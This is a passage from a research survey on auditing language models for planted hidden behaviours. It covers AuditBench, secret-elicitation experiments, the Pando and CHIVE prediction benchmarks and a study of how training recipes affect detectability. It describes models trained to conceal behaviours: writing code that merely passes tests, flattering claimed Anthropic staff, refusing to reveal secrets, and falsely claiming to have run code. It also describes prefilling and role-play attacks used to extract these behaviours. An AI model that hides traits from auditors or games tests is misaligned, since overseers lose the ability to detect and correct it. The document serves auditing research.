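One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expresses only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with the SAE. The SAE report included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent then noticed that the model objected to regulating AI but not to regulating other things.

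If the SAE had made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two sets of runs would arise less than 2% of the time. But the researchers picked this example from many comparisons, some of which would show such a gap by chance. This model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune the tools. Agents did better on it with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The SAE provided a real lead, but an auditor could have found the behaviour more reliably without access to internals.

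Another model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, probably because their reports were based on general questions that did not lead the model to represent Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's turn, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with weaker concealment and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version with weaker concealment. The sampled users often claimed to work at Anthropic, as many had in the model's training conversations. The agent tried claiming to work for different AI companies and saw the favouritism.

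The result for the model that writes code to fit the tests is more discouraging. The model's SAE report contained a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. It missed the behaviour because it never gave the model an impossible problem and checked whether the solution was genuine.

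### Why good evidence can go unused

A tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found it by also testing each tool outside an investigation. In one test, a model saw only the tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, the tool passed if a judge that knew the behaviour rated at least 10% of the tool's outputs as strong evidence for it.

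The second test makes a tool look more useful than it is, because relevance is much easier to see when you already know the answer. For example, a feature for programming formats is one of many features about ordinary subjects, and it looks like a clue only to someone who knows that the model cheats on tests. Hindsight therefore explains part of the gap. The researchers recognise that confirming a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it, and they used these tests mainly because full investigations were too expensive to run for every design decision.

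Other studies score tools in a similar way. In their work on model organisms, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant an activation oracle's descriptions were to the known trait, and reported the highest score across the layers they tried. An auditor who doesn't know the trait can't choose the best layer this way.

Hindsight does not explain everything, because the agents also failed to use tools that worked. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models. When agents used prefilling, they often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway, so the model was no more likely to reveal a hidden behaviour.

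Some tools also distracted the agents from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. The summaries did help agents find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. Petri's preset scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they seldom covered everyday habits like these.

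Honesty steering misled the agents more directly, because steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. An agent that compared a steered answer with an unsteered one found a striking difference and spent its time investigating it.

Agents can misread evidence from black-box tools too. For the model that grows more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the change plainly, but agents still reported it as sycophancy.

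A stronger auditor might close much of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless concludes that current tools such as activation oracles give interpretability agents no clear gains. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from a different test, in which agents predicted a model's responses to edited prompts.

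### A trait nobody planted

Some AuditBench models also acquired an undesired trait by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan a sample of 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations for odd behaviour that the researchers had not planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the audited model failed to stop after its answer and wrote a reply from the user, often a reaction to what it had just said. All but five of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO.

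The cause was a mistake in the data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, always on the side marked as good. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the success rates given here are for the retrained models. On prompts chosen to bring out the fault, the worst-affected model showed it in 66.3% of responses before retraining. Afterwards the rate was 0.6%, and those remaining cases were false positives.

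The researchers found this acquired behaviour by reading outputs in bulk and confirmed it by tracing it to the training data. They used internals only afterwards, when they compared the activations and answers of three of the retrained models with those of the original Llama. They found no invented user turns, but they did find some milder side effects, such as stating a specific parameter count for PRISM-4, which the model could not know.

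### Guessing a secret

AuditBench agents look for a behaviour without knowing what it might be. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* sets an easier task, in which the auditor knows what kind of secret the model has and only needs to guess its content. Cywiński and colleagues used the Taboo models, the user-gender models and a side-constraint model. The user-gender models conceal what they have inferred about the user. The side-constraint model obeys an encoded instruction in each request, such as to reply in Polish, but will not reveal the instruction.

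The auditor was a much smaller language model, to imitate a future in which the audited model is more capable than its auditor. For the side-constraint model, the researchers deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode the instruction itself. It had five guesses and was scored on the closest. For the other two models, it had one guess. A random guess at the user's gender would be right half the time.

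The researchers selected SAE features by a score that favours strong but unusual ones:

score(f) = (average strength of f at the chosen tokens) × log(1 / d_f)

Here d_f is the share of all text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average strength of 2 that is active on 0.1% of text scores 2 × log(1000) = 13.8. A feature with an average strength of 10 that is active on half of all text scores only 10 × log(2) = 6.9. Ranking by strength alone would put the second feature first, although a feature active on half of all text is unlikely to reveal a secret.

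The first set of prompts were ordinary requests, and the model's answers to these can reveal its secret. The auditor saw one exchange, alone or with the output of a white-box tool. Both the logit lens and the SAE improved its guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before fine-tuning. Those readings did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful information must have come from fine-tuning. The exception was the side-constraint model, because the original Llama could already partly decode the instructions.

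Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than descriptions of SAE features did. This is unsurprising when the secret is a single word or one of two genders, but it might not hold when the secret is a goal or a preference.

The second set of prompts asked the model directly for its secret, and it usually refused. Prefilling the answer and having the model write the user's turn each worked in over 90% of cases on the side-constraint and user-gender models. White-box tools improved on the auditor's unaided guesses but did worse than these two methods. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves white-box tools nothing to find. The same limit applies to any white-box audit that reads activations only while the model is refusing questions about itself.

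Almost nothing worked on the Taboo model when the auditor asked for the word directly. Prefilling did better when the auditor also requested the word in another language, apparently because training had suppressed only the English word. Adding random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment had little effect by itself in any of the three cases, but it improved results on Taboo when combined with prefilling.

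In an earlier draft of the paper, white-box methods performed best on Taboo. The researchers later realised that they had trained the model on little besides the secret word, so the word affected its activations almost everywhere. They retrained it with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material, and the advantage disappeared. A detail of how the test model was made can thus reverse a ranking of audit methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* found similar differences for activation oracles, even between models that showed a planted behaviour equally strongly.

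Prefilling works only if the service lets the auditor write part of the model's answer, and newer models can sometimes tell that they did not write it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected prefilled openings that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual answer without mentioning the opening. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) have since moved from studying models with planted secrets to studying models that already withhold information.

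### Auditing by further training

An auditor with access to the weights can add to them as well as read activations. Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained an introspection adapter, a single small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The auditor adds the same adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour and asks it to describe that behaviour.

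On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool at the time. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected the benchmark, and scaffolded text completion now reaches 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the adapter still performs best. The adapter has an advantage over white-box tools that only read activations, because it produces a specific claim that an agent can test. On 50 of the 56 models, at least some of its descriptions were correct.

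The adapter's descriptions also include false claims. AuditBench models that do not sandbag claimed some kind of sandbagging in 15.8% of responses with the adapter. Over 100 general questions, the Llama model that pleases reward models disclosed 16 of its 52 possible habits with the adapter, up from two without it, but it never disclosed the goal behind them.

The adapter is also weaker on traits the model had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours in models before training an adapter on them, and the models described those behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses. When they planted the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Activation oracles have a similar weakness.

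Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training in a different way. They train the audited model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small random fraction p of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour, but hides it in most situations, should need fewer changes to start showing it openly. They compare the result with unrestricted training:

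R(p) = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them)

The first test used five small models that misbehave only when their instructions say that nobody will review the responses. In that case, one of them leaves out warnings about obvious dangers. Under ten attacks based on prefilling and role-play, these models and harmless controls showed the behaviour equally often, so the attacks could not be used to distinguish them. Training 5% of the weights separated all five from their controls.

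The method also distinguished the Qwen3-14B versions of seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen. The training examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly, so the auditor's suspicion does not have to be exactly right. However, Kane and colleagues chose these seven models because they showed their behaviours clearly.

A more interesting result concerns a trait that no researcher planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. An auditor using this method can test for a behaviour without finding the situation that triggers it, but must think of the behaviour first. Kane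 and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

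## Predicting a model's answers with and without access to internals

In most auditing games, an agent with an interpretability tool also chooses what to ask the model, so it may succeed because of better questions rather than the tool. A stricter test gives every agent the same prompts and answers, gives some agents readings from the model's internals as well, and has every agent predict what the model will do next. Two 2026 benchmarks, Pando and CHIVE, work this way. In both, most of the tools tested did not improve predictions.

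### The elicitation confounder

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) describes the "elicitation confounder", an error in which a white-box tool gets credit for something that prompting would also have revealed. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to work out that a model adds chocolate to recipes to get higher scores from reward models. If the model would have revealed this when asked, the audit is no evidence that the SAE helped. To find out whether it did, researchers need to compare this auditor with one who only prompts the model.

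A tool can also be credited with finding information that was already in the model's input, as with activation oracles that answer from the nearby text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method similar to an activation oracle on questions such as which currency a country uses. The method answered 64% correctly using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of the same model, given only the original text and the question, also scored 64%. For Ministral 8B, the score was 68% with the text alone and 61% with the activations.

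### How much a look inside could add

Zhong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the benefit of a white-box tool. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V any explanation the model gave, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information listed:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

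The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore W. The term I is conditional mutual information, the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If W doesn't reduce that uncertainty, the gain is zero, even if W contains a lot of other information about the model.

For example, suppose the examples and explanation put the probability of "yes" at 60%. The best guess is "yes", which is right 60% of the time. If the tool's output raises the probability to 90% in half of cases and lowers it to 30% in the other half, the best guess is "yes" in the first half and "no" in the second. Those guesses are right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average, a gain of 20 percentage points.

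The proof first shows that the gain can't exceed the average shift in the probability, which is 30 points here. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits that shift based on the information gained, I. Here I is 0.205 (using natural logarithms), so the limit is √(0.205/2), or 32 points. If the output had moved the probability only to 65% or 55%, the best guess would still have been "yes" and the gain would have been zero.

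The formula describes perfect predictors. A real agent may overlook a pattern in the examples until a tool highlights it, so a tool can improve the agent's predictions without adding new information.

### Hidden rules in 720 small models

To control what prompting could reveal, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small assistant model, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's price and colour, and each rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of them.

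The models also differ in how they explain their answers. The researchers trained a third of them on answers alone. They trained another third to follow the answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off", and the rest to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from a different rule that shares no fields with the real one.

Every auditor gets the model's answers to the same ten random inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule that fits them, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The auditors differ only in what else GPT-5.1 receives, such as a list of SAE features or the model's own explanation. The researchers get this explanation by prefilling the answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

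One of the car models has a rule that depends only on fuel economy. In its ten examples, it said yes to the cars that got 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon, and no to the six that got between 35 and 59. RelP, the attribution method described earlier for circuits, gave fuel economy an average score of 20.7 and horsepower, the next-highest field, 9.8. GPT-5.1 proposed that the model says yes to cars that get 32 miles per gallon or less, and this rule correctly predicted 97% of the other answers.

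The RelP scores were hardly necessary, since no other single field separates those ten cars. The example also comes from a later version of the RelP auditor, which gave GPT-5.1 a list of candidate rules produced by a program, with this rule at the top. Auditors given only the examples averaged 94.4% on rules with one field.

A tool can help more when the rule is harder, but the auditor may not be able to use what the tool finds. Another model's rule depends on colour, horsepower and drivetrain. RelP ranked these three fields highest, but GPT-5.1 left horsepower out of its proposed rule, and its predictions were only 75% accurate. Ten examples can't cover all 16 endpoints of a tree that tests four fields, even if the auditor knows which fields matter.

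The table gives the average accuracy over rules of all sizes:

| Given in addition to the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
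| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points on either side, so the SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing made no clear difference. RelP improved accuracy in all three groups.

The middle column shows the elicitation confounder. When models explain themselves truthfully, white-box access through RelP adds 6.4 points over the examples alone, but asking the models for their reasons adds 8.8. RelP has an advantage over asking only when the explanations are missing or false.

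Even there, part of RelP's gain may reflect how poorly GPT-5.1 used the examples. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and predicts by a vote among them. With no access to internals, it scored 77.1% on the models without explanation training and 78.5% on those with false explanations, where RelP scored almost the same. However, the program is designed to assume, correctly, that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor wouldn't know.

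RelP helped more with identifying the fields in the rule. The researchers scored each proposed rule on how many of its fields were correct and how many of the correct fields it included. On models without explanation training, the combined score was 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% with the examples alone. RelP would therefore be more useful than the accuracy figures suggest to an auditor who wants to know what a model's decisions depend on but doesn't need the exact thresholds.

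### Representing a topic and computing a decision

A model has to represent many things in its input that don't affect its answer. For instance, one Pando model answers yes for used cars and no for new ones. Given a prompt about a used BMW, some of its active SAE features concerned the condition of items, but others concerned the BMW brand, vehicle safety and specific car models. Those other features would probably also be active in a model that decides by price, so they show that the model represents the topic, but not what determines its answer. RelP ranked the car's condition first, though only slightly ahead of its price.

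To measure this difference, Zhong and colleagues had each tool score the fields in 80 car models, using the five fields with only two possible values. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the rule used that field:

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
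|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Simple gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE, strongest features | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE, strong but unusual features | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens, for example, gives some fields high scores in every model, whatever the rule. RelP's scores mostly depend on the rule.

The last row is puzzling because gradients alone do carry information about the rule. The explanation is probably that the researchers scored an SAE by the feature labels that mention each field, and the labels of the features with the largest gradients hardly ever mentioned cars. Those features may have carried the information without their labels showing it, so this part of the result reflects the labels as much as the SAEs.

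The SAEs and transcoders were trained on the original Gemma, not the fine-tuned models. One of the benchmark's creators explains in a recap of *Pando* that retraining them would have been expensive, and that using relevant data might have leaked extra examples to the auditor. The creator also describes repeatedly adjusting a tool until it seemed to work on a few test cases, then finding that the improvement was not statistically significant.

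The researchers also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours looking for a better auditor. It tried 78 versions and discarded those based on SAE features, attention weights and several other signals. The best version improved on RelP by only one or two points.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Pando's rules are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study odd behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE takes prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

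In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. *Would this change your answer?* reports what happened when the investigator edited the prompt:

| Edit | Responses with the error |
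|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining the two parameters | 73% |

The two names together evidently led Gemma to expect a range from min to max. The surrounding code had nothing to do with it.

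From each investigation, the researchers took up to two edits that had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and up to two that had changed it by 15 or less. Removing unclear cases left 1,294 edits for Gemma. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and the edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA.

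The researchers scored how often a predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that worked than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

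None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The results were similar for a second audited model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls. Having Claude Fable 5 work overnight on the prompts and settings for each tool did not improve the results either.

### Why the readings did not help

The predictors did use the tools and sometimes benefited. For the randomNum error, *Would this change your answer?* reports that the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names were misleading.

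In another case, the NLA's explanations misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions. The explanations described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

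To predict the effect of an edit, the predictor needs to know which part of the prompt causes which behaviour. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the part and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Among 479 edits that changed behaviour, a judging model found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Checking the NLA's output at every token of the conversation, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

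Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that worked but also for 30% of those that didn't. Adding them to the predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by 0.001, so the conversation already contained nearly all of their useful information.

The NLA also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Perhaps it treated the absence of a stated cause as evidence that there was none, although causes hardly ever appear in the NLA's output.

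Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour gave better results. After training, Qwen3-8B did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. Qwen therefore appears to have learned general facts about its behaviour, which another model could also learn, and to have gained nothing measurable from access to its own internal state.

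### Objections to the two tests

Pando's models are small, and its rules are unlike the goals or loyalties an auditor worries about. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for harder ones. That argument is reasonable for the methods compared with RelP when they are judged as general tools, but a simple rule is not necessarily easy for an SAE to capture. An SAE's dictionary may have a feature for flattery or secrecy, but it is unlikely to have one for answering yes when fuel economy is below 32 miles per gallon. The setting also favours RelP because every relevant field appears in the text as a few specific words, while a hidden goal might not correspond to any particular words in the prompt. The recap of Pando therefore treats the negative results as more trustworthy than the positive ones.

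CHIVE used larger models and natural behaviour, but its predictors could only read activations, not change them. It excluded steering and patching because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is meant to guess. An auditor has no such restriction and can use interventions to get the causal evidence that reading activations doesn't provide.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge whether the writer of a story was in the wrong, with and without a user comment suggesting that the writer was. The comment lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, though the model mentioned the comment in only about a quarter of the responses they checked.

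The researchers looked for where the comment had its effect by feeding the model the same response after each version of the prompt and comparing its predictions for every next token. They then copied activations from one run to the other at the question and at punctuation and line breaks. This removed 19.3% of the difference between the predictions, far more than copying at the same number of random positions. This is good evidence that part of the comment's influence passes through those positions, but most of it remains unexplained. The method also requires running both prompts, and by then the auditor already knows that the comment changes the answer.

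Another defence is that audits mainly need hypotheses, which an auditor can test afterwards, so a tool doesn't have to predict anything reliably. CHIVE questions whether hypotheses are so hard to generate. Two older Claude models were given descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an NLA, including Claude's replies in Russian, but weren't told the causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses. If a capable model can list the plausible causes, the harder job is to pick the right one, which is what CHIVE tests.

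This argument works best when an auditor has already noticed something odd. The researchers also knew the answers when they wrote the four descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. They acknowledge that finding the hidden trait of a fine-tuned model is a different task. In the audits of the model that pleases reward models, agents with an NLA succeeded more often than those without one, and CHIVE's results don't contradict this.

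Samuel Marks, one of CHIVE's creators, considers it a fair test that should lower confidence in the tools. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he adds that he expects interpretability to be most useful where behavioural tests are hard to build. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check this by behaviour, an auditor would need a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is very difficult to make.

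An NLA might reveal that the model suspected a test, but the auditor also needs to know whether the suspicion changed what the model did. The tools failed to support this kind of causal claim in CHIVE. The CHIVE paper therefore treats such claims as only suggestive when they rest on activation readings alone, and recommends testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible.

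## Whether results on deliberately trained models carry over to ordinary ones

CHIVE tested tools on odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. The behaviour was already visible, so the researchers could check its cause by editing the prompt. Researchers can't do this for a hidden trait in an ordinary model, so if an audit of a commercial assistant finds nothing, they don't know whether it missed something. Most scores for audit methods therefore come from model organisms, which are deliberately trained to have known traits.

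Those scores are useful to a working auditor only if planted traits are about as hard to find as traits that ordinary training produces. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, gave reasons to doubt this. Researchers usually plant a trait by narrow fine-tuning, which means training on data about little else. Such training doesn't constrain how the model behaves on other subjects, so strange side effects can appear there. It can also make the trained subject far too prominent in the model's activations, and what the model learns may be fragile.

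Slocum had seen the second problem when models he had trained on false facts brought them up in only loosely related conversations. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found the false facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them. Their work grew into the 33-model study *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

Cloud and Slocum also give reasons the results might carry over. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and post-training is much narrower than pretraining. A scheming model's activations might also represent scheming when the conversation is about something else. However, ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in the 33-model study, so the worry that results won't carry over applies at least to tools that read average activation differences.

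### Three quirks and seven recipes

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the method of planting matters when the planted trait stays the same. The researchers used two small assistant models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless quirks, each with a trigger (the subject that brings it out) and a reaction:

- When asked about baking cakes, the model repeats some of eight false facts, such as that the oven should be at 450°F or that a cake should cool in the freezer.
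- When asked for food suggestions, it favours Italian dishes.
- When the subject is military, it mentions submarines.

Six of the seven training recipes start from a model already trained as an assistant. They use transcript distillation, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, imitates how a quirk might arise by accident. The researchers repeated OLMo's preference training, whose data is public, after altering a small part of the data. For the Italian quirk, they found comparisons about food and had a Gemini model rewrite the preferred answers to bring in Italian dishes. The rewritten comparisons made up about 1.2% of the 378,301 in the dataset. The model acquired the quirk while learning everything else it normally learns at this stage. Gemma's preference data isn't public, so they gave Gemma an extra round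 of training on an altered version of OLMo's data.

Together with repeat runs and alternative datasets, this produced 61 model organisms.

### Matching how often the quirk shows

A quirk that appears in most answers is easier to find than one that appears in few, whatever the training method. To separate the two effects, the researchers measured each model's quirk expression rate (QER):

QER = responses that show the reaction / responses to prompts containing the trigger

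The researchers measured the QER by collecting one response to each of 435 trigger prompts and having a language model judge whether it showed the quirk. For example, if 133 responses contained a false baking fact, the QER would be 133/435, or 30.6%. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all the models with the same quirk had similar rates. Almost all ended up within six percentage points of the integrated version. On prompts unrelated to the trigger, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

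A match to within six points is looser for a weak quirk than for a strong one. The OLMo models with the submarine quirk had rates of roughly 75% to 80%, so the differences between them were proportionally small. Rates for the Italian-food quirk ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, and OLMo scored 3.0% even without the quirk. Some of the differences between the Italian-food models could therefore still come from how strongly they show the quirk.

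### How far the recipes differ

For the submarine quirk, the logit lens gives a clear picture of the spread. The researchers applied it to the difference between the quirky model's activations and those of OLMo before preference training, and added up the probability of tokens related to the quirk. The table gives the results at the last layer:

| Recipe | QER | Probability on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
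| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often than the model trained on transcripts alone, but its quirk is 20 times less readable by this measure. The researchers left the two document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison because an investigator could often guess their quirk from answers to unrelated prompts.

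The recipes did not rank in the same order across all the quirks, tools and base models, but integrated DPO was usually at or near the bottom. With activation oracles and with steering, it scored lowest or second-lowest for nearly every quirk on both base models. With the logit lens, it scored highest for the Italian quirk, but that score comes from a middle layer where the readings for this quirk were no higher than noise.

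The source of the training text mattered too. The researchers made a second set of submarine models from comparisons invented by a language model, not adapted from existing ones. These models mentioned submarines about as often as the first set but were harder to interpret with the tools. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tried this only with the baking quirk, which was hard to interpret even without shuffling.

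### Students of quirky models

Readability dropped most when the researchers added one more step. They had each quirky model answer prompts about its trigger subject, then trained a fresh model, the student, to imitate the answers. The student always had the other architecture, so OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students from OLMo teachers. This prevented subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits even from unrelated data if both started as the same model.

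The researchers trained 96 students, matched their QERs to those of their teachers, and tested them with activation oracles. An oracle described how the student's activations differed from a reference model's on 20 unrelated prompts, and a language model that had not been told the quirk tried to identify it from the descriptions. It named the quirk correctly 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for students of such models.

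The teacher's own training made a large difference:

| Model tested | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| Students of ordinary DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The proposed explanation is that directly trained models pick up the unnatural style of the data used to plant the quirk. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise normal writing. The low scores are therefore more relevant to ordinary models, which developers often train on text that other models wrote.

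Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, though. Some teachers were instructed to show the quirk rather than trained to, and their students were among those whose quirks were easiest to identify. But the instructions also made the teachers show the quirk in up to 12.5% of responses to unrelated prompts, and some of the students revealed it in ordinary answers, so the comparison is confounded.

### SAEs and the reference model

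The researchers also tried an SAE on 12 of the Gemma models but left it out of their main results because it found so little. They took the features that were more active than in the original Gemma on 50 general prompts and counted how many had labels related to the model's quirk. To estimate noise, they scored models with one quirk as if they had the other. Only one of the 12 models exceeded the noise threshold of 5.7%, with 6.2% of its features related to the quirk.

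All five submarine models tested did exceed the noise level on prompts about military subjects, but an auditor would have to suspect the subject already to choose such prompts. The test used a single dictionary of 16,384 features at one layer, and a larger dictionary might do better. The noise estimate was also based on only seven scores. Still, the result agrees with AuditBench, where an SAE report on general questions gave agents little help.

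Nearly all the stronger results in the study depended on a reference model. For the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens gave relevant tokens 68.7% of the probability when applied to the difference between two models, but about 0.001% when applied to the quirky model's own activations. Activation oracles also did better with a reference model. Without one, their scores for the Italian quirk hardly varied between recipes, so comparing recipes that way would have missed large differences.

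The researchers tried two reference models, the model from before preference training and a sibling that had been through the same preference training without the quirk. The oracle and steering results were often similar with either reference, but the logit lens results differed widely.

### Whether unrelated data hides a trait

The 33-model study found that mixing ordinary text into the training data reliably made planted facts harder to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* found a less consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

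One likely reason is that the earlier study did not match how strongly the models showed the trained behaviour. It added ordinary text while keeping the amount of data about the false facts fixed, and the models came to believe the facts less firmly. In the later study, the researchers compensated for any such weakening, often by training on more quirk data. For example, the OLMo baking model trained by DPO alone was trained on 2,688 comparisons, all about baking. Its mixed counterpart was trained on 13,504, and roughly half of those were about baking, which is about two and a half times as many baking comparisons. This can't be the full explanation, because belief in the false facts fell only a little in two of the three models in the earlier study, while the traces faded in all three.

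The models may also have overfit to different degrees. The earlier models were each trained on 40,000 documents about one subject. In the later study, the training data for each document-trained OLMo model included at most 960 documents about its quirk, so there may have been less of a trace for the unrelated data to remove.

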